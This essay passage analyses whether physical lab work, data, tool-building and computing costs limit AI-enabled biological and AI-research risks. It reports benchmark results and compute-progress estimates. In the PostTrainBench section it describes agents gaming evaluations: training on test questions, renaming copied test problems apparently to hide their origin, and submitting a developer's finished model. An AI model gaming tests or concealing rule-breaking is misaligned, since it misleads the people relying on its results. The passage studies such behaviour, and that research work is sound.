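OpenAI has published two legitimate experiments that show how the division of labour is changing. In the first, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on a routine laboratory procedure in each round. Human scientists did all the handling and measured the outcome, and OpenAI gave the best results back to the model for the next round. The procedure became 79 times as efficient.

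In the second, robots took over most of that work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by changing the mixture of ingredients. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, software checked that the robots could physically perform them, the robots ran them, and the model used the data to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

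People still improved the procedures and handled the chemicals, and OpenAI says that some practical details of laboratory work need experienced operators. The result also covers just one protein and one production system, and a machine could read it more easily than the answers to most biological questions. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the team chose that protein because it glows green, which gives a fast and unambiguous signal of success.

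James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is far harder to automate. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Models do much worse when they get few attempts. DeepTech's Chinese article *AI科学家的最后一关* ("The AI scientist's last hurdle", 2026) reports on the AISLE test, whose organisers connected seven models to two real automated laboratories, which ran 4,079 harmless experiments. In the hardest task, the models had to match a target colour by mixing eight ingredients, and none of 54 runs met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for this kind of search in a simulation and 16.46 on real equipment.

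The organisers sometimes introduced a hidden error in how the equipment measured liquids. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs, but the model that had been best at searching failed in all three of its runs. In one run, Claude noticed that something had changed but kept mixing old and new data until the last round.

Most of AISLE's search tasks allowed only 12 rounds of experiments, whereas Ginkgo tested an average of about 6,000 mixtures per round for GPT-5. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a large number of attempts can make up for some weakness in judgement. An actor who can make very few attempts needs a model that chooses them well.

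Slow experiments leave even less room for error. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave AI agents a simulated year to find the best way of running four greenhouse compartments. Across 48 sites, three low-cost models did about as well as a grower's standard settings and clearly worse than an established statistical method. The models planted in two large batches, so nothing they measured while the crops grew changed what they planted. More expensive models might have done better.

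Models are improving at reading experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw data from real experiments, including failed ones and ambiguous images. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7%, according to DeepTech, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its mistakes were basic. In one counting task, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high.

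Choosing the next experiment is harder for AI agents. On LabBench, the best agents met about 41% of all the criteria. Reilly and colleagues found that agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. But when the researchers provided one-sentence hints, GPT-6 Astra got five decisions right that every agent had previously got wrong. The researchers' company produces data for training and testing such agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

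A model running an unattended laboratory gets no such hints. These scores are therefore evidence of a barrier for an unskilled user who rents robots, but much weaker evidence of one for a skilled user, who can make the choices and leave the analysis to the model.

Legitimate scientists have skill, colleagues and laboratory services, but for many of them experiments are still the slow part. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested ideas. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

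A backlog of experiments supports the claim that laboratory work limits how fast research can go. A bottleneck argument depends on the stronger claim that the work won't get done at all, but laboratories can have a backlog and still finish experiments steadily. A threat actor with one project and no interest in publishing might accept a delay that would frustrate a working scientist.

### From "the model cannot" to "nobody will"

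If outside help counts, the inability premise changes from "the model cannot do the step" to "nobody will do the step for the model". That makes it a claim about society rather than about software that the developer can test.

The second claim requires different kinds of evidence. Auditors could send laboratory services harmless test orders and count how many they stop. Surveys and police records could give some idea of how often people report suspicious requests. Prices and catalogues show what automated laboratories can do and for whom. AI companies can measure how long they take to notice misuse.

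The new claim may be at least as strong as the old one. Most trained biologists would refuse to help with a mass killing, and governments can strengthen screening and oversight, whereas they can't make a skill harder to learn. But these protections can fail even if the model doesn't change. In one of the five biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. When Claude refused a request, the service could pass it to another company's model.

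Some of the protections are also voluntary. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credited Anthropic with catching the five cases but stressed that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably identify a skilled user's intent. It now argues that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified.

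If developers accept that reasoning, a safety case that cites a model's inability to perform physical steps should also name the people and institutions expected to refuse to perform them, and explain how the developer would find out if they stopped refusing.

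## Can a model build a tool that does what it cannot?

When the missing step happens on a computer, a model may be able to find or make software that performs it, and so may not need a helper or a laboratory.

Protein structure prediction is a harmless example. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape is hard to work out from the chain. A general language model that tried to write down the position of every atom would almost certainly get most of them wrong. But a model working as an agent, able to run programs and use the internet, could download and run AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. The user would then have the structure, even though the language model itself would be no better at predicting structures than before.

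A model has direct capability at a step if it performs the step itself. It has capability within a resource budget if it can obtain or build something that performs the step, given stated amounts of money, computing, data, time and help. Let M be the model, B the budget, and q(π) the quality of the result that a plan π produces. Capability within the budget is then the best result of any plan open to the model:

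C(M, B) = max q(π), over all plans π that M can carry out within B

A larger budget can't lower C, because every plan that the smaller budget allowed is still available.

| Budget | Best plan for predicting a protein's structure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Guess | Poor |
| Internet access and a rented processor | Download AlphaFold 2 and run it | Good |
| Many processors and the training data, but no internet | Train a new prediction model | Perhaps good, but slower and more expensive |
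| Many processors, but no internet and no data | Guess, or program what is known of the physics | Probably poor |

The language model is the same in every row, so the claim that it cannot predict protein structures is incomplete without a stated budget.

### Using, adapting and building

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three ways in which agents could put biological AI models to work:

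- Using an existing tool requires access to it, and enough skill to run it and interpret the output.
- Adapting a tool, usually by training it further on new data, also requires a copy that the user can change.
- Building a new tool requires a design, working code, computing and training data.

Agents can already use such tools, though unreliably. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a protein-design project that people could misuse, and withheld the project's details. The project had one planning task and eight execution tasks, and each model got ten attempts at each task. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight execution tasks. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 2.7% chance of completing the whole project without an error, and even that assumes the model has correct inputs at every stage,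 which the testers supplied.

Eleven human experts tried three of the tasks without AI. On average, they scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro at operating a design tool (0.86 vs. 0.76) but lower at planning (0.55 vs. 0.88) and picking the best results (0.70 vs. 0.92).

Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Those refusals are evidence that the companies' safeguards worked on this project, but they don't show what the models could do without safeguards, so they can't support an argument that the models are unable to do the tasks.

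The GovAI analysis includes a case study in which one of its authors, an AI engineer with no biology background, used a coding agent to adapt a biological model in a weekend for about $760.

Building a tool takes more work, but often much less than building a leading language model. Righetti and colleagues point out that three MIT graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do such work by themselves. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three published design tools, and gave them the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. Each attempt had 12 hours on one processor and no internet access.

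| Tool | Claude Opus 5's average score with the full paper (original tool = 100%) | Average cost per attempt, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (least complex) | 100.7% | $12.73 |
| Protein sequence design | 109.5% | $19.22 |
| Protein structure generation (most complex) | 22.8% | $31.24 |

A score above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool overall. Each score covers one measure of quality, and the agents could concentrate on that measure in a way the original developers had no reason to.

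None of the four agents reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original's scores, averaging about 100%, but it did so with a lookup table that returned known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their structures contained a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the 100 structures from the original tool.

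The agents may also have remembered some of the answers, because two of the tools have public code. An automated check found clear signs of recalled details in seven of the 72 attempts and weaker signs in another 17. Agents might therefore do worse at building an unpublished tool.

### Why data may remain the bottleneck

The agents in this test didn't have to collect any data, which may be the hardest part of building a biological tool. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that took scientists decades to gather and cost about $12 billion, or 12,000 times as much as the original training run.

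The Protein Data Bank is free to use, however, so nobody has to spend $12 billion to copy AlphaFold 2. That figure is closer to what a newcomer would have to spend if nobody had collected the structures. Data is therefore a barrier mainly where scientists have not yet taken the necessary measurements, or where the owners keep them private.

For those problems, better code and cheaper processors help only up to a point. An agent can write a training program in an hour and rent the computing power to run it, but a model can't learn a fact about nature that neither its data nor existing theory contains. Someone has to do experiments to establish that fact. A data bottleneck in biology is therefore partly a laboratory bottleneck, and people, services or robots might overcome it as they do other laboratory barriers.

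Righetti and colleagues think data "may be a strong bottleneck" but give several reasons for doubt. The amount of data a tool needs probably varies between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict. Some narrow but harmful abilities might need little data and computing. Drug companies and research funders are also paying for large new datasets, some of which could be misused. And AI agents might assemble datasets from results scattered across the appendices of published papers.

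The analysis recommends limiting access to the most worrying new datasets. If data is the necessary step, such limits could work somewhat like guarding fissile material. But a thief can copy a dataset and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a single leak could remove the barrier for everyone.

### How well agents adapt language models

The most thorough measurements of agents as toolmakers come from outside biology. They concern post-training, which turns a raw language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) had agents post-train four small raw models for seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, writing and health advice. For each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, an agent had ten hours, internet access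 and one H100, a powerful AI processor, but no starter code or training data.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' improvement may have been superficial, because the raw models often failed because they answered in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%.

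Agents did better when a task was narrow and easy to score. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software functions, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. The agent had only this test to prepare for, whereas Google had trained its version to do many things. A threat actor who needs a tool for a single step also wouldn't care how well it did everything else.

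Some agents cheated. The rules prohibited training on the test questions or submitting a different model, but an automated judge flagged 23 violations among five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and once renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up after several failed attempts and submitted the developer's finished model.

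Flagged runs received the raw model's score, which is right for a test of training skill. But outside the test, downloading a finished model works too, so a test that forbids such substitutes can underestimate what a model could obtain within a budget.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% on the full benchmark. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for still newer agents on a revised version, which uses one raw model, Qwen3-4B, and six benchmarks.

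| Agent | Version | Raw model | Agent's model | Developer's model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 15.5 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

The two versions are not strictly comparable, but Fable 5.1 beat the developer's model on writing, health advice and coding. It fell furthest behind on competition mathematics, where it scored 25 and the developer's model scored 53.

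### The same model with more help

These scores depend heavily on the software and methods the agent is given. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 on the full benchmark with ordinary agent software and 39.0 with *TrainExplorer*'s, which has the model plan strategies from published research and change one component at a time. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference on a related set of six benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 41.1 with a structured search for good training recipes and 15.4 with the best alternative method.

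One reason may be that agents working alone tend to stick with their first idea. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 post-training attempts and found that agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time. A single instruction partway through could improve the result by up to 17.44 points over letting the agent continue alone. Agents may therefore achieve much more when the budget includes a person who checks in occasionally.

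People can also train an agent to be a better trainer. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on records of stronger models doing this work. Its score rose from 13.1 to about 30, level with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method to raise GLM-5.3 from 36.6 to 48.2 on the revised version, although their training records included material related to one of the six tests.

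A much larger budget let agents train a model about as good as the developer's. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight processors each for 104 hours, and the project cost about $12,000. The agents worked as a team, without research advice from people, to train raw Qwen3-4B into a single general-purpose model. It scored 67.3 on six tests, against 66.5 for the developer's updated version of Qwen3-4B. On separate tests that the agents did not know about, it scored 48.2 against 47.9. These margins are too small to show that the agents' model was better.

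By contrast, Opus 5.5 scored 47.8 on the revised PostTrainBench, where the developer's model scored 61.2. Opus 5.5 started from the same raw model but had only ten processor-hours for each benchmark, whereas the team had about 3,300 in total. Computing time doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues also provided starter code, cleaned public data and software that managed the experiments. The tests and the developer's version were different too. Still, the ten-hour result understated what Opus 5.5 could build.

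The comparison may be less informative about biology. The agents could use plenty of public data, and its publishers had generated much of it with stronger language models. A model can write more text to train on, but it can't produce new measurements of a protein without an experiment or a reliable simulation.

### Why a successful build gives only a lower bound

If an agent carries out plan π within a given budget and gets a result of quality q(π), its capability within that budget is at least q(π). It could be higher, because another plan might have done better.

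The lower bound also applies only to budgets that are at least as large as the one tested and include everything the agent received. ReproBAIT shows what agents can build when given the training data, but not that they could collect it themselves.

A bottleneck argument requires an upper bound, which is a claim about every plan within the budget, including plans that nobody has tried. To support one, a developer would need to:

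- state a budget at least as large as the threat actor's, including help from people
- check which tools the model could download or adapt, since it need not build what it can copy
- try to get the best out of the model with good agent software, extra training and many attempts, and without refusals
- give a reason why untried plans would fail too, for instance that every plan needs data that does not exist and that nobody could gather within the budget

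Without a reason to think the model cannot build the tool, the developer has only a series of failures, which have the same limits as any failed capability test. A reason based on missing data is promising because it applies whatever code or computing power the model uses. But it is itself a bottleneck argument, and its necessity premise is that no tool could do the job with less data or a different kind of data.

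Testers can at least check whether success was possible in the time allowed. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original training code for the most complex tool under the same 12-hour limit, and it scored 0%. The agents may therefore have failed on that tool because they had too little time or computing power, rather than too little skill. For the protein sequence tool, the original code reached 89% of the published performance, while Opus 5 exceeded 100%. So the original code's score within the budget isn't an upper limit on what an agent could achieve.

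Test budgets are also small compared with what an attacker might spend. An attempt in ReproBAIT cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the task. The poorest attacker in Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template has $1,000, enough for more than 30 attempts at the most expensive task. If an attacker can measure how well each tool works, as the agents in ReproBAIT could, only one attempt has to produce a good result.

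## Does the need for large-scale computing hold?

A thousand dollars pays for dozens of attempts to build a small biological design tool, but training a leading language model costs far more. Two bottleneck arguments rely on the high cost of computing. The first is that a harm requires a dangerous model, and only a few companies and governments have enough computing to train one, so nobody else will have one. The second is that even if AI systems become excellent AI researchers, they can't improve AI rapidly, because they have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing.

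The two arguments need separate answers. Copying last year's best model may become cheap while research on next year's becomes more expensive.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations. A processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need nearly 800 years, and 10,000 of them would need about a month. At $2 an hour per processor, renting them would cost about $14 million, not counting data, staff and failed attempts. A group with $14,000 could pay for 10²² operations, a thousandth of what it needs.

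That gap shrinks over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data is also part of it. They express it as the factor by which the required computing falls each year. If that factor is 3, a model that took 900 units of computing two years ago would take 100 today.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known older estimate, about 3-fold a year, and covers models from 2012 to 2023. In a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho now gives a best guess of 10-fold a year and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation,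 gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the same data.

### Why the estimates differ

The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. The newer figures are also meant to include post-training. One estimate in the Epoch AI guide is that post-training made early reasoning models about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests.

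MIRI also measures a narrower quantity, catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through only the models that reached it with less computing than any model before them. The median of the resulting rates is 16-fold. An average that gives some levels more weight, based on the author's judgement, is about 60-fold.

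All these estimates rest on little data, since companies rarely publish how much computing they use. Extrapolating from two or three models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The statistical model behind the 3-fold figure wrongly assumes that all companies are equally good at training at any given time. Ho accepts that this kind of assumption could bias an estimate a long way in either direction.

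Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can also make progress look faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the training compute. Analysts who count only the student's training will record a gain of more than thirty-fold, although the teacher had to be trained first. A threat actor does save this compute if a suitable teacher already exists and will answer the actor's questions.

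Better data has a similar effect. Developers used to train on mostly unfiltered web pages but now use carefully selected text and examples written by other models. Epoch AI's guide attributes much of the measured progress to this change and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Part of the cost has therefore moved from computing to data.

Finally, some methods save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient. That is a bold extrapolation, because the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ operations.

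If the pattern is right, a yearly average is a poor guide to any particular capability. The computing needed for an advanced capability may fall sharply when developers adopt a new design, then barely change until they find another. The computing needed for a modest capability may have fallen much less.

### How long a gap lasts

With a rate of progress, however uncertain, one can work out how long a gap in computing will last. Let N be the number of operations the dangerous model needs today and B the number that the group can afford. The gap is G = N/B. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, it will be N/rᵗ after t years. The group can afford the model once this equals B, which happens when rᵗ = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

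t = ln G / ln r

For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives 6.3 years at 3-fold a year and 1.7 years at 60-fold. Ho's 80% interval, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, gives a range from ten years to less than two.

Computing also gets cheaper, and groups can raise more money. If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year and the group's budget grows by a factor of b, the gap closes faster:

t = ln G / (ln r + ln h + ln b)

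Righetti and colleagues estimate that the cost of training AlphaFold 2 fell about 20-fold between 2021 and 2026, which implies that h is about 1.8. The table uses that value for a 1,000-fold gap.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Same hardware prices and budget | With cheaper hardware | With cheaper hardware and a budget that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
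| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |

The time needed to close a gap grows with the logarithm of its size, so at 10-fold a year a million-fold gap takes six years to close, only twice as long as a thousand-fold gap. If the group raises ten times as much money at the start, a thousand-fold gap falls to a hundred-fold gap, which takes two years to close at the same rate instead of three.

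The formula assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and that the group can use the new methods. Companies keep many methods secret, so an outsider may progress more slowly than the industry. Even so, under most of these estimates, the need for computing on this scale keeps a dangerous model out of a group's reach for only a few years.

### Getting a model without training it

A group may not have to wait at all if someone else has already trained the model and released its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers.

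The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each open model with the first public closed model that had scored at least as well on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

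Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer.

Other measures give somewhat different lags. On Epoch AI's own index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. Barry's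 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months, which is longer than Raschka's figure in at least this one dangerous field.

Even ten months is much shorter than the three years it would take to close a 1,000-fold gap at 10-fold a year. Once an open model has a dangerous capability, a group can download it instead of training its own, so training is no longer a necessary step, whatever it costs. But a high score on a general index doesn't show that a model has a particular dangerous capability, so a developer would still have to test the open models for it.

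Running a large model takes powerful processors, but far fewer than training one, and the cost is falling too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices collected from April 2024 onwards and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The most capable models may therefore become affordable soonest, at least relative to their starting prices.

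A group could also use much less computing through distillation, which means asking a strong model many questions and training a smaller one on the answers. But the strong model's developer can block dangerous requests or close accounts that send suspicious numbers of them. As Epoch AI's guide points out, distillation also doesn't take anyone beyond the capabilities of the largest existing models. It can spread a dangerous capability but is unlikely to create one. Agents can already do some of the training work, at least for small models.

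A developer who rents processors doesn't need to own a data centre but still has to pay for them, and the cloud company has a chance to notice what they are being used for. A customer who wants 10,000 processors for a month stands out, and the provider can ask questions. If the computing requirement falls a thousandfold, the same job needs ten processors for a month, which looks like an ordinary order from a small company. Checks on large customers therefore protect against a particular model only until someone can train it with a small order.

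### A fixed danger level or a relative lead?

A reasonable reply to these points is that the leading companies are advancing too. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used for the largest models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. The companies also benefit from better algorithms, often before anyone else does.

Suppose that a leading company starts with 1,000 times as much computing as a small group, and that both have access to the same methods. The company increases its training compute 4.5-fold a year, while the group's stays the same. If better algorithms cut the computing needed 10-fold each year, the group can train a model as capable as the company's first one after three years. But by then the company has about 91,000 times as much computing as the group (1,000 × 4.5³), so the group is further behind the frontier than when it started.

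Which of these facts matters depends on the harm. If a certain level of help is enough to develop a weapon, the danger depends on when the group reaches that level, not on whether better models exist elsewhere. A lead of three months or three years delays the danger by that long but doesn't remove it.

A relative lead matters more when the leader can use it for defence. A company with a better model might find and repair a software flaw before an attacker with an older model can exploit it, which raises the level of capability the attacker needs. Defenders would still have to install the repair. In biology, defence often involves making and distributing physical products such as vaccines, so a better model may take much longer to help. A developer who says attackers will always be behind should therefore explain what the leaders will do with their advantage, and how quickly.

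### Why AI research might need more computing

Rapid progress in algorithms would weaken the claim that few people can train a dangerous model. Some researchers expect AI systems to produce such progress by themselves. If AI systems can do AI research, they can design better AI systems, which then do better research, and so on. People call this loop a software intelligence explosion when it speeds up without more computing power.

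The bottleneck argument is that research needs both labour, which means the thinking done by people or AI systems, and research compute, which is the computing used for experiments. AI systems could increase the supply of labour very quickly, but they can't build data centres as fast. On this argument, a shortage of compute would limit how much more research the extra labour could produce.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how far labour can make up for missing computing. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, the company will use about 2% more computing per researcher. If σ is close to zero, the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions and will hardly change the ratio.

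Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which σ stays constant. With research compute K, labour L and a weight γ between 0 and 1 for the importance of computing, research effort is:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

To see what σ does, set K at 1, give both inputs equal weight and let labour grow:

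| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K, which is 2 in this example. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

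But a ceiling can be very high. With the same equal weights and σ at 0.9, it would be 512 times the starting level, so AI research could speed up greatly before reaching it. An estimate of σ slightly below 1 would therefore support the claim that computing eventually limits research, but not the claim that progress will stay slow.

Whitfill and Wu then ask when progress would become explosive. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate θA^φF^λ. Here θ is a constant, φ describes how existing progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms mean more labour. The conditions for an explosion are:

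- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Whether an explosion can happen therefore depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

### Two estimates that disagree

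Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, that would suggest that computing can easily replace labour.

When they counted computing in raw operations, they found this and estimated σ at 2.58. But researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the current best, which keep getting bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing by how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Although the price of an operation fell, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra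 labour is useless without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ with raw operations | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates with frontier experiments are all near or below zero, but this consistency may result more from the data than from how research works. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so under this assumption it never changes. The calculation therefore can't show what companies do when they can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

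The estimates that use raw operations rest on better data but are less consistent. A different way of calculating the price of computing lowers σ to 0.89, below the key threshold of 1. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. All of them come from a time when people did nearly all the research, so they may not show what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

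The need for large-scale computing depends partly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. AI systems doing research might be better than people at choosing and interpreting such tests. But small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's guide.

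The evidence on the transformer raises a similar problem for the expected explosion. If most past progress came from using a few methods at ever larger scales, faster research alone would not reproduce it, because the gains also required more training compute. Ho thinks this makes an explosion less likely but still possible, because better training data might improve models without larger training runs, and AI systems might find methods that human researchers have missed. Ho gives about a 15% chance that, once AI systems do AI research, software would improve 100,000-fold within a year.

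Computing may not be the only limit. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), GovAI researcher Tadepalli looks at the labour side of the problem in more detail. Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI progress can speed up AI research. It can raise capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, or efficiency, which is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

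In the model, an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with a fixed amount of computing, so each task gets less of it.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research. If the return is above 1, doubling the research done so far more than doubles what it produces, which is enough to keep the loop accelerating. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the loop requires.

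Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect the spread of published estimates and the data are too noisy for a precise figure. The result suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

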